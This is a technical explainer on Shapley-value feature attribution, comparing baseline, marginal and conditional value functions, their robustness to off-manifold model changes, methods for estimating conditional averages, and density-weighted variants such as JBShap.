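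Lin and colleagues tested the same idea with two logistic regression models of four features, with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). The first two features were identical in the data, so the models made the same predictions on all real inputs. Their conditional attributions were almost equal, but their baseline and marginal attributions could differ widely. When the researchers lowered the correlation between the first two features, the models became easier to tell apart on the data and the conditional method's advantage shrank.

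The comparison comes out differently for changes to the explicand. Suppose a model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. With Baseline or Marginal Shapley, v(S) has the same limit, because the absent features take the same values before and after the change. With Conditional Shapley, changing a known feature also changes the distribution of the absent ones, and the limit becomes

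L + 2B·M

The constant M is the most that the probability of any event under that distribution can change per unit of distance between the known values. In each case, multiplying the limit by 2√n gives the bound for the attributions.

If the features are independent, M is zero. For Gaussian features with variance 1, where two have correlation ρ and the rest are independent, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). This is about 0.6 for ρ = 0.5, 1.5 for ρ = 0.9 and 5 for ρ = 0.99. So for a model with L = 1 and B = 1, a correlation of 0.9 raises the limit from 1 to about 4. Conditional Shapley is less sensitive to what a model does off its data, but can be more sensitive to small changes in the explicand.

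To test these bounds, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 500 synthetic data points and added random noise to 50 explicands. The attributions always changed by less than the bounds. The largest changes were greater for the conditional method than for the other two, and increased with the correlation between the features. But the bounds were very loose. At a correlation of 1, the bound for the conditional method is infinite, while the measured changes were finite. In that setting, two features are always identical in the data, but the noise made them differ, so the altered explicands were off-manifold.

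On a wine-quality dataset and on images of handwritten digits, attributions changed less under noise when the networks were trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so tends to reduce L. On the wine data, this was true for all three ways of filling in features.

Robustness alone is not enough, because a method that always returns zero would be perfectly robust. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested whether attributions change when a model changes drastically, by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. On the wine data, the attributions from Shapley values and similar methods diverged from the originals faster than those from Integrated Gradients did. They should diverge when little of the original model remains.

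Shapley's formula isn't the source of the instability either. Lin and colleagues consider all linear rules that satisfy efficiency and keep each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Among these, the Shapley value has the lowest worst-case sensitivity to changes in v, when changes in v and in the attributions are both measured by Euclidean distance. Making the attributions more robust to a model's off-manifold outputs requires changing the value function.

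### Two definitions for rare inputs

Measuring the difference between two models by their largest gap in output gives a change at a very rare input the same weight as an equal change at a common one. Two other definitions of robustness allow larger changes where data are scarce, but still require the value function to remain stable.

Yeh and colleagues weight each change by the data density. A value function is strongly T-robust if

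|f1(x) − f2(x)|·p(x) ≤ e at every input x

always implies

|v_f1(S) − v_f2(S)| ≤ T·e for every coalition S

The constant T must work for all models and all data distributions. The condition allows the models to differ by e/p(x) at an input x. If e is 0.001, they may differ by 0.01 where the density is 0.1, and by 100 where it is 0.00001. Where the density is zero, they may differ by any amount. For continuous features, e also depends on the units. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100, so the weighted size of the same change to the model is also divided by 100.

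Taufiq and colleagues instead choose a region Z with positive probability, such as one that contains 99% of the data. A value function is subspace T-robust on Z if

|f1(x) − f2(x)| ≤ e at every input x in Z

always implies the same limit, T·e, on the change in v(S), whatever the models do outside Z.

Taufiq and colleagues proposed this definition because they consider strong T-robustness too restrictive. Strong T-robustness limits the difference between two models to e/p(x) wherever the density is positive, so it does not cover models that are identical on 99% of the data and differ without limit on the rest. Subspace T-robustness covers such models, but it allows a change of only e at a rare input inside Z, where the density-weighted condition would allow more. The boundary of Z also matters, because an input just inside it counts fully and one just outside does not count at all.

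The models f and g are close by some of these measures and far apart by others:

| Measure of the gap | Gap between f and g | Largest permitted difference in v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap at any input | 1 | 1 |
| Largest gap after weighting by probability | 0.01 | 0.01·T |
| Largest gap on Z = {(0,0), (1,1)} | 0 | 0 |

Under Baseline Shapley, v({1}) differs by 1, so strong T-robustness would require a T of at least 100. If each mismatched input had a probability of one in a million, T would have to be at least a million. No fixed T works for every distribution, so Baseline Shapley is not strongly T-robust. Subspace T-robustness on this Z allows no difference, so Baseline, Marginal and Conditional Shapley all fail it.

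This failure is general. Taufiq and colleagues consider any region Z that leaves out some of the data, and add a constant K to the model everywhere outside it. When no features are known, Marginal and Conditional Shapley both use the model's average output, which rises by K times the probability that a data point falls outside Z. If 1% of the data lies outside Z, a K of 1,000 raises the average by 10, and a larger K raises it further, even though the model has not changed on Z. The density-weighted value functions fail similarly, while ManifoldShap, which evaluates the model only inside Z, meets the robustness condition with T = 1.

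This helps to explain why Frye and colleagues regard Conditional Shapley as robust to changes off the data manifold, while Yeh and colleagues dispute this. The theorem of Lin and colleagues supports the claim of robustness if "off the manifold" means inputs that cannot occur. The guarantee no longer applies if the term also includes rare inputs, though the damage may still be small. If a model's outputs are probabilities, changing them on 1% of the data moves the overall average by at most 0.01. The average conditional on a coalition's known values can move much more if those values are themselves rare.

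Taufiq and colleagues also measured the effect of changing a model outside Z. Their data had two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.85, and the true model returned the first feature. They created an altered model by adding five times the second feature to the output outside a region that contained an estimated 99.9% of the data. Both models had a test error of zero. Interventional Shapley values gave more weight to the first feature at all 500 points they examined for the true model, but more weight to the second feature at over half of those points for the altered model.

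### Why Baseline and Conditional Shapley fail the density-weighted test

Comparing f and g shows that Baseline Shapley is not strongly T-robust, but the comparison is inconclusive for Conditional Shapley, whose v({1}) differs by only 0.02 between f and g. A different example shows that neither method is strongly T-robust.

Let the data have two independent standard Gaussian features, with density

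p(x) = (1/2π)·exp(−(x1² + x2²)/2)

The original model is f1(x) = x1. The altered model f2 equals f1 except when x2 is between 3.999 and 4.001, where it adds a constant C. Fewer than one data point in three million falls in this band. The explicand is (0,4) and the baseline is (0,0).

The models differ only inside the band, where the difference is C. The density in the band is highest near x1 = 0, at about 0.00005, so the density-weighted change is at most about 0.00005·C.

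For the coalition that contains only the second feature, baseline Shapley evaluates the model at (0,4). The result is 0 for f1 and C for f2, so v({2}) rises by C. Conditional Shapley holds x2 at 4 and averages over x1. Since x1 still has a mean of zero, the average is 0 for f1 and C for f2, and v({2}) again rises by C.

Strong T-robustness would require C ≤ T × 0.00005·C, so T must be at least about 19,000. For a similarly thin band around x2 = 5, with the explicand moved to (0,5), T must be at least about 1.7 million. The required T grows without limit as the band moves outwards, so no finite T is enough for every band.

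Yeh and colleagues' published proof follows the same steps, but adds C only where x2 exactly equals a chosen number. These inputs form a line, which has probability zero. This is not a problem for Baseline Shapley, which evaluates the model at single points, but it is for Conditional Shapley. Probability theory defines the average of f(X) given X2 = x2 only up to changes on a set of x2 values with probability zero, so one can assign both models the same average at the chosen number, and the difference of C disappears. The usual formula for Gaussian conditional densities restores the difference, but using it is an additional convention.

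A band avoids the problem because it has positive probability, so the conditional averages of the two models must differ by C throughout the band, except possibly on a set of probability zero. The example is also closer to a real model, since most neural networks compute continuous functions. A continuous function cannot jump to a separate value on a single line, but it can rise steeply at one edge of a band and fall again at the other.

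One can object that the explicand also lies in the band, so the prediction being explained has changed from 0 to C too. Someone who asks about this prediction would want the attributions to reflect the change. Any value function that gives the full coalition the value f(x) and accepts explicands of arbitrarily low density will fail strong T-robustness in this way, however it treats the hybrids. The density-weighted value functions avoid this failure by giving the full coalition the value f(x)·p(x). ManifoldShap keeps f(x) but can avoid the failure by accepting only explicands whose density exceeds a fixed threshold.

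The objection is weaker for Baseline Shapley, which also fails in the comparison of f and g, where the explicand and the baseline are both common. For Conditional Shapley, the example depends on the explicand being rare. If the explicand were (0,0), the band would be weighted only by its own tiny probability in the conditional averages, changing them by less than a millionth of C.

### A conflict between dummy, efficiency and the data region

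In general, no attribution method can have all three of these desirable properties: the attributions don't depend on the model's off-manifold outputs, unused features get zero, and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference.

Suppose the two binary features always match, as in the original example by Janzing and colleagues, so that the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1). Suppose also that attributions depend on a model only through its outputs at these two inputs. The argument then takes four steps:

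1. The models f(x1, x2) = x1 and g(x1, x2) = x2 have the same outputs on the data, so they must receive the same attributions.
2. Since f does not use the second feature, the dummy property gives that feature zero.
3. Since g does not use the first feature, the dummy property gives that feature zero as well. By the first step, both features therefore receive zero in both models.
4. Efficiency requires the attributions for the explicand (1,1) to add up to 1 if the reference is the output at (0,0), or to ½ if it is the average output. They add up to zero, which is a contradiction.

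The argument does not use Shapley's formula, so replacing it with another way of dividing credit would not help.

Baseline and Marginal Shapley satisfy the dummy property and efficiency, but they do not rely on the data alone. Conditional Shapley does not satisfy the dummy property, and it assigns ¼ to each feature in both models. The density-weighted value functions and ManifoldShap also give credit to the unused feature in this example.

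Without efficiency, a method could return zero for both features, which explains nothing. A more useful option is to treat the two features as a single player and attribute the whole difference to the pair. This removes the contradiction, since both models depend on the pair. It does not show which of the two features the model uses, but that cannot be determined from the outputs on the data.

The conflict remains when the match is imperfect. Let each mismatched input have a small probability q. With the baseline (0,0), the dummy property and efficiency force the attributions to be (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. The density-weighted gap between the models is q, so under strong T-robustness each v(S) can differ by at most T·q, and each attribution by at most 2T·q. Each attribution differs by 1, so T must be at least 1/(2q). This lower bound is 50 when q is 0.01 and grows without limit as q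 approaches zero. A value function that satisfies both properties for every model therefore cannot be strongly T-robust.

Similar conflicts arise whenever one feature can be calculated from others. If a dataset from a single year contains both age and year of birth, a model that uses only age can make the same predictions as one that uses only year of birth. This conflict disappears when features are independent, because every combination of their values can occur and f and g can be distinguished from the data. Most real datasets lie between these extremes, and the amount of data needed to tell two such models apart depends on how often one feature's value doesn't match what the other would predict.

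## Does averaging over the conditional distribution solve the problem?

Conditional Shapley fills in absent features with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. This greatly reduces the influence of rare hybrid inputs, but it also gives credit to features the model ignores. The example with two binary features that match 98% of the time shows both effects.

The explicand is again (1,1), and model f returns the first feature. With neither feature known, the average output is 0.5. With the first feature known, the output is 1. With only the second known, the first is also 1 with probability 0.49/0.50 = 0.98, so the average output is 0.98. The two-player formula gives

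φ_1 = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.98) = 0.26

φ_2 = ½ (0.98 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.24

Marginal Shapley does not condition the first feature on the second, so v({2}) stays at 0.5 and the attributions are (0.5, 0). The results for model g, which returns the second feature, are the same with the features swapped. The table also includes a model that returns 1 only when both features are 1.

| Model | Baseline Shapley, baseline (0,0) | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
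|---|---|---|---|
| f, returns the first feature | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.26, 0.24) |
| g, returns the second feature | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0.24, 0.26) |
| 1 only if both features are 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.255, 0.255) | (0.255, 0.255) |

All three models have the same outputs on the common inputs (0,0) and (1,1), and Conditional Shapley gives them almost the same attributions. If a model's output at the rare input (1,0) rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the first feature's attribution rises by 0.5 under Baseline Shapley, 0.245 under Marginal Shapley and only 0.005 under Conditional Shapley. Conditional Shapley protects less against such changes when the explicand itself is rare, which is why it is not strongly T-robust.

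The drawback is that the second feature, which f does not use, receives 0.24, almost half of the total. If the features match with probability m, the unused feature receives (2m − 1)/4, which is zero when the features are independent (m = ½) and ¼ when they always match. Its credit depends on how closely the features are related in the data, and researchers disagree about whether that is an error.

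### The case for conditioning

Frye and colleagues argue that Marginal Shapley can give incorrect explanations, hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes such as sex, and produce unintelligible explanations of high-dimensional data such as images.

To test for incorrect explanations, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which is a tree-based outlier detector, classified every point correctly. Since only the first five features were anomalous, they counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five had the largest attributions. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The error rate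 for conditional explanations was far lower at every noise level.

The errors come from the hybrids. Suppose an outlier has five values near 1 and fifteen near 0, and the coalition contains three of the fifteen. If the baseline is an ordinary point with all values near 1, the hybrid has three values near 0 and seventeen near 1. It looks like an outlier, although the three known values are consistent with each other.

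Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records of 49,000 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in the output when the recorded sex, the sensitive attribute, changed. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and were equally accurate. The average marginal attribution for sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional attributions were similar for both.

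This can happen whenever the other features carry the same information. If sex could be calculated exactly from them, a developer could replace the model's entry for sex with that calculation, and no prediction on real data would change. The marginal attribution of zero is accurate in the sense that changing the entry no longer affects the output, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the model treats men and women alike.

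In the image example, which used handwritten digits, the conditional attributions followed the pen strokes, while the marginal ones were fainter and more scattered. In the marginal calculation, adding a pixel had a large effect only when the coalition already contained most of the image, because smaller coalitions produced hybrids that the network could not recognise. The claim that the conditional explanations are easier to understand is based on looking at the pictures.

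Frye and colleagues also examine averages over a whole dataset. If each attribution explains the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, the average attribution of a feature can be read as its contribution to the model's accuracy. They give an example in which the two features could stand for the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and the label for death. Half of the patients are severely ill, and 90% of these receive intensive treatment, compared with 10% of the others. The predicted probability of death is

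f = 0.2 + 0.7 × (severe illness) − 0.1 × (intensive treatment)

where each feature is 0 or 1. The average attribution for treatment is −0.023 with the marginal value function and 0.054 with the conditional one. Frye and colleagues consider the negative value misleading because it suggests that including treatment makes the model less accurate. They found a large negative value in real data too, for a network that predicted the age of abalone (a shellfish) from closely correlated weights and lengths.

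The same example also provides an argument against conditioning. For a severely ill patient who received intensive treatment, the marginal attribution for treatment is −0.05 and the conditional one is +0.11. Treatment lowers the risk of death in the model, but the conditional attribution is positive because intensive treatment is a sign of severe illness. A doctor who read the conditional attribution as the effect of treatment would wrongly conclude that treatment raises the risk.

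Conditional attributions are better suited to measuring how informative a feature is. If the model's output equals the true probability of the label given all the features, the conditional v(S) equals the probability of the label given only the features in S. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicted whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and used Shapley's formula to divide the accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the average conditional attributions of the original forest.

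### The case for the marginal distribution

Janzing and colleagues start from a different question, which is what happens to the output when someone sets certain inputs by hand. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks a value that someone sets, as opposed to one that is merely observed. The answer is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, because entering one value by hand leaves the other entries unchanged. The argument requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the outside world, only that the inputs determine the output. On this view, software that replaces the marginal average with a better estimate of the conditional one makes the attributions worse.

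Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models, using simulated Gaussian data and measurements from smartphone motion sensors. They define the correct attribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, and marginal attributions come much closer to it than conditional ones. This is almost inevitable, because the marginal Shapley value of a linear model is exactly that product. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional values depart from that product but cannot establish which definition is right.

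The causal argument also doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation. Setting an input by hand is well defined even when it creates a combination absent from the training data, but the model's output may then be meaningless. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two are known and the third comes from another row, the third will almost never equal their product, as it does throughout the training data.

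### Explaining the model or explaining the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that marginal Shapley values suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, while conditional Shapley values suit someone who uses the model to learn about relationships in the data, so neither value function is right in general.

A linear model shows what is at stake. Let f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and let the explicand be (1,1,1). The marginal attributions are (1, 2, 3), the model's own coefficients. If the data are Gaussian and the second and third features have correlation ρ, the conditional attributions are

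(1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2)

With a correlation of 0.9, the conditional Shapley values are (1, 2.45, 2.55). The correlation almost erases the difference between the values for the second and third features, although one feature's coefficient is 50% larger than the other's.

Chen and colleagues use loan applications as an example of explaining a model. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the order came from the marginal attributions. As with Janzing's experiments, the test favours the marginal method by design. The model's log odds are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its mean lowers them by exactly its marginal attribution. The result is still relevant to an applicant who wants to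 know which entries drive the bank's decision.

Their example of explaining data uses real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional attributions found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions, because genes the lasso had dropped still shared credit with the correlated genes it kept.

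An elastic net is a linear regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Its marginal attributions recovered the genes about as well as the conditional calculation did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher interested in the data can therefore sometimes change the model and keep the simpler value function.

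Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, the conditional method gave it credit and gave the other features less. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help to detect bias, since a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. They acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for a sensitive one.

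Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and draw a more negative conclusion. They object, among other things, that conditioning makes the attributions depend on which redundant features the analyst includes. Suppose A and B are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns 1 only when both are 1. If both are 1 in the explicand, each receives 0.375. If we add a feature C that always equals B, the attribution for A rises to 0.417 even though no prediction has changed. B and C receive 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. Marginal Shapley would leave A and B at 0.375, provided the model does not use C.

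Some of their objections apply to both value functions. If a model multiplies independent features with mean zero, they all receive equal credit, whatever their values. For an explicand with values 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each feature receives 0.5. Attributions can also be a poor guide to action. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so x receives an attribution of +2. The person might conclude that raising x further would help, but any change would lower the score.

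Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance, and recommend methods designed for specific uses. Chen and colleagues reply that each value function is meaningful in its proper context. This answers the objection that there are two conflicting definitions, as long as whoever presents the attributions states which question they address. But Marginal Shapley still relies on hybrids, and Conditional Shapley is still sensitive to duplicate features.

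### How to estimate a conditional average

Conditional Shapley requires estimating an average for each of the 2^n − 2 coalitions that contain some but not all of the n features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP to estimate these averages, arguing that its assumption of independent features can give very wrong explanations even for linear models. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, later sorted the methods into classes. Some generate values for the absent features and average the model's outputs, while others predict the average directly by regression.

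The simplest method is to take each coalition and average the model's outputs over all the rows in the data that match the explicand on the coalition's features. This works for a few binary features, as in the survey on drug use, but when features are continuous or numerous, too few rows match exactly.

A softer version gives more weight to rows that are more similar to the explicand. It measures the distance d between the known values in the explicand and in each row, allowing for the scales and correlations of the features, and assigns the row the weight

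w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The estimate is the weighted average of the model's outputs on inputs that combine the explicand's known values with the remaining values from each row. The bandwidth σ controls how similar a row has to be to the explicand to get much weight. With σ² = 0.1, a row at distance 0.3 has a weight of 0.64 and a row at distance 1 has a weight of 0.007. A very large bandwidth weights all rows equally, which turns the method into Marginal Shapley. A very small one leaves too few rows for a reliable average. The method also runs the model on hybrids, but they are less extreme because the rows resemble the explicand.

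Parametric methods assume a formula for the data distribution. If the features are jointly Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the absent features are also Gaussian once the coalition S is known. Their mean is

μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S)

and their covariance matrix is

Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · Σ_S,rest

The program estimates μ and Σ from the training data, draws samples from the conditional distribution and averages the model's outputs. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, if one has the value 2, the other has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. A Gaussian copula extends the method to features that are not normally distributed. It replaces each value with the value of the same rank in a normal distribution, applies the Gaussian formulas, and converts the samples back to the original scales.

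Generative models learn the distribution without such a formula. Frye and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses an input into a few hidden variables and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. They add a masked encoder, which receives only the known features. To generate a sample, they draw hidden variables from the masked encoder's distribution, and the decoder turns them into a complete input. During training, a penalty keeps this distribution close to the one the ordinary encoder produces from the complete input.

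Regression can estimate v(S) without generating inputs, because the conditional average of f(X) is the prediction from the features in S with the smallest expected squared error. The training data are real rows, with the original model's predictions as labels. One can train a separate regression for every coalition, which means 1,022 regressions for ten features, or a single surrogate model for all coalitions. Each step of training the surrogate picks a row and a coalition at random, replaces the absent features with a marker such as −1, and adjusts the surrogate to predict the original model's output.

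In their comparison, Olsen and colleagues found parametric methods the most accurate when the assumed distribution was nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions take long to train but then produce explanations quickly, while sampling methods do most of their computation when generating each explanation.

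### Objections to the estimates

Yeh and colleagues argue that these estimates can fail badly. The case against exact matching is the simplest. If every value in the explicand is unique in the data, the only row that matches any known feature is the explicand itself. The estimate of v(S) is then f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, whose value is the average prediction. A feature contributes something only if it is the first to join, and each of the n features is first in 1/n of the orders. All of them therefore receive

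φ_i = (f(x) − average prediction) / n

even if the model uses only one of them.

A surrogate can have the same problem. Yeh and colleagues prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible error on its training data reproduces the matching estimate exactly. For a given set of visible values, the best prediction is the average output over the training rows that share them. If only one row has those values, the best prediction is that row's output, which a sufficiently flexible surrogate can memorise.

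They illustrate this with the model f = 10·x1 − 10·x2 and three independent standard Gaussian features. The explicand is (3, −3, 10), so its third value is extreme but irrelevant to the model. The correct conditional attributions are (30, 30, 0). But if the explicand is in the data, no other row has a third value near 10, and an estimator based on similar rows sets v(S) to 60, the entire prediction, for every coalition that contains the third feature. If it estimates the other coalitions correctly, the attributions are (15, 15, 30), and the unused feature gets twice as much as each of the others. In their test, a surrogate based on nearest neighbours gave the third feature more credit than the other two received on average, even with 100,000 rows. Sampling from a smoothed density brought its share close to zero with more than 10,000 rows.

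The theorem describes a surrogate that fits its training data perfectly, but practitioners do not aim for a perfect fit. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual rows too closely, makes a regression interpolate between similar rows. Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularisation may prevent convergence to the matching estimate. They maintain that a surrogate still cannot capture the true conditional average, because it depends only on the original model's outputs for rows in the dataset. This limitation applies to any regression on a finite sample. It matters more when the sample covers the inputs near the explicand poorly, and a value ten standard deviations from the mean is close to the worst case.

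Test data can reveal memorisation. For a new row, the expected squared difference between the model's output and the estimated value of a coalition has two parts:

E[(f(X) − v̂(S))²] = E[(f(X) − v(S))²] + E[(v(S) − v̂(S))²]

where v̂(S) is the estimate. The first part is the variation that the known features cannot explain, which is the same for every estimator. The second is the estimator's own error. Differences in the total score therefore measure differences in accuracy, even though nobody knows the true v(S).

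Frye and colleagues report this score, averaged over coalitions. On the drug survey, the scores were 0.0436 for exact matching, 0.0441 for their surrogate, 0.0536 for the autoencoder and 0.0634 for marginal sampling. On the abalone data, which include continuous features, they were 0.0200 for the surrogate, 0.0293 for the autoencoder and 0.0647 for marginal sampling. A surrogate that had only memorised its training rows would be unlikely to do so well on new ones. But a good average score does not rule out large errors for unusual explicands, and it offers little protection against tampering. When Yeh and colleagues altered a surrogate to reduce the credit for sex in a model of income, the surrogate's score on validation data changed only from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

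They object that the masked autoencoder's samples need not keep the known values. The decoder produces a complete new input, and nothing forces the visible part to match the explicand. When Yeh and colleagues trained such a model on small photographs, the samples changed a truck's colour and a dog's ear in parts of the image that were supposed to stay fixed. The resulting average is therefore not conditioned on exactly x_S. Pasting the known pixels back into the sample would restore them but create another hybrid whose parts may not fit together.

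### Regression without retraining

With a separate regression for each coalition, no single model has to handle them all, but training thousands of regressions is slow. Olsen and Christensen save time by using TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data that was pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes labelled rows together with new ones and predicts the missing labels without further training. For each coalition S, they give it only the columns in S and use the predictions of the model being explained as the labels.

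They first tested the method on simulated data with eight Gaussian features, where the true Shapley values can be calculated. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and fell with distance. They fitted a smooth regression with curved effects and two interactions to 1,000 rows, then explained its predictions for 250 others.

Parametric methods were the most accurate, partly because their assumption about the distribution was correct. They did notably worse when Olsen and Christensen repeated the test with a non-Gaussian distribution. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. Generative models were more accurate than TabPFN when the features were independent, about equally accurate at a correlation of 0.3, and less accurate at 0.5 and 0.9. TabPFN averages eight predictions for each row by default. Using only one hardly affected accuracy and reduced the total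 run time from 210 to 64 seconds.

The five tests on real data used the same squared-error score as Frye and colleagues, so lower values are better. Marginal Shapley uses the method listed in the table as independent sampling. The score measures that method's error in estimating the conditional average, so a poor score doesn't count against it for someone who wants the marginal average.

| Dataset | Features | Model explained | Independent sampling | Best method without TabPFN | TabPFN, separate regressions |
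|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | Projection pursuit (smooth) | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | Projection pursuit (smooth) | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Partial least squares (linear) | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census income) | 14 | CatBoost (tree-based) | 0.041 | about 0.027 | 0.029 |

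TabPFN had the best score on the first three datasets, where the models being explained are smooth. On the full abalone data it took about four minutes, compared with almost twelve hours for the best earlier method, a variational autoencoder, though the two ran on different hardware. Separate projection pursuit regressions scored 1.185, almost as good as the autoencoder, and also took less than four minutes. On the diabetes data, ordinary linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds, while the TabPFN runs that reached 0.125 took at least twelve minutes.

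Where TabPFN is not the best method, Olsen and Christensen describe it as only marginally worse than the best. That is fair for the census data, where TabPFN took three days to run and a tree-based alternative took 35, but not for the wine data. On the wine data, separate random forests scored 0.071, while the versions of TabPFN scored between 0.129 and 0.145, and the worst of them was no better than independent sampling. A random forest's output changes in steps, which are hard to reproduce with a smooth regression.

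Using TabPFN as a single surrogate worked less well. When Olsen and Christensen gave TabPFN complete rows as examples and then hid whole columns in the rows to be predicted, it did worse than independent sampling on three of the datasets, probably because its synthetic training data contained few tables with entire columns missing. Adding examples with the same columns hidden improved the results considerably, but separate regressions were generally still more accurate. Separate regressions, however, require one pass for every coalition, or 16,382 passes for the 14 features of the census data, and each additional feature roughly doubles the number.

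## How does weighting by data density work, and what has been proved about it?

Conditional Shapley requires estimating an average for every coalition, and a model's outputs at rare inputs can still strongly affect it. Yeh and colleagues propose a simpler calculation that keeps the single hybrid input of Baseline Shapley and multiplies the model's output there by the data density. A hybrid that rarely occurs in the data then has little effect on the attributions.

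### Two density-weighted value functions

Joint Baseline Shapley, or JBShap, uses the value function

v(S) = f(x_S, x'_rest) · p(x_S, x'_rest)

where p is the data density. This is Baseline Shapley applied to the product f·p instead of f. If the model outputs the true probability of a label given the features, the product is the joint density of the label and the hybrid.

In the example with two binary features that match 98% of the time, take the model f(x1, x2) = x1, the explicand (1,1) and the baseline (0,0):

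| Features in the coalition | Input evaluated | Probability p | Output f | v = f·p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | (1,0) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| second only | (0,1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| both | (1,1) | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |

The two-player formula gives

φ_1 = ½ (0.01 − 0) + ½ (0.49 − 0) = 0.25

φ_2 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (0.49 − 0.01) = 0.24

The attributions add up to 0.49, the difference in f·p between the explicand and the baseline. Baseline Shapley gave attributions of (1, 0), because the first feature alone raised the output to 1. With the density weight, the first feature alone is worth only 0.01, because the input (1, 0) is rare. Nearly all the value appears when both features are known, so they share it almost equally.

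Random Joint Baseline Shapley, or RJBShap, averages the same quantity over random baselines B:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, B_rest) · p(x_S, B_rest)]

Yeh and colleagues do not specify a distribution for B, and Taufiq and colleagues draw B from the data. In the example, v({1}) is then 0.25, v({2}) is 0.245 and v({1,2}) is 0.49. With no features known, the value is 0.49² + 0.01² = 0.2402, because each input's probability enters twice, once as the chance of drawing it and once as its weight. The attributions are about (0.127, 0.122), roughly half as large as before, mainly because almost half of the baselines equal the explicand and contribute nothing.

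| Model | Joint Baseline Shapley | Random Joint Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| f, returns the first feature | (0.25, 0.24) | (0.127, 0.122) |
| g, returns the second feature | (0.24, 0.25) | (0.122, 0.127) |
| 1 only if both features are 1 | (0.245, 0.245) | (0.125, 0.125) |

Under Joint Baseline Shapley, as under Conditional Shapley, models that agree on the common inputs have almost the same attributions. For example, raising a model's output at (1,0) by 1 raises the first feature's attribution by 0.005 under both methods.

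### The link with Conditional Shapley

The resemblance has a simple algebraic cause. Suppose the baseline values of the absent features have a constant density c over all their possible values, and write u for those values. Then

v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, u) · p(x_S, u) · c du

The joint density p(x_S, u) equals p(x_S) · p(u | x_S), so

v(S) = c · p(x_S) · ∫ f(x_S, u) · p(u | x_S) du = c · p(x_S) · E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

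The random joint value is therefore the conditional value multiplied by c·p(x_S), so dividing by c·p(x_S) recovers the conditional value. Yeh and colleagues instead divide by p(x_S)/c, which is correct only when c is 1.

The constant also depends on the coalition, because a uniform distribution over more absent features spreads its probability more thinly. For two binary features, c is ¼ when both are absent, ½ when one is absent and 1 when neither is:

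| Features in the coalition | c | p(x_S) | Conditional value of f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| first only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| second only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.245 |
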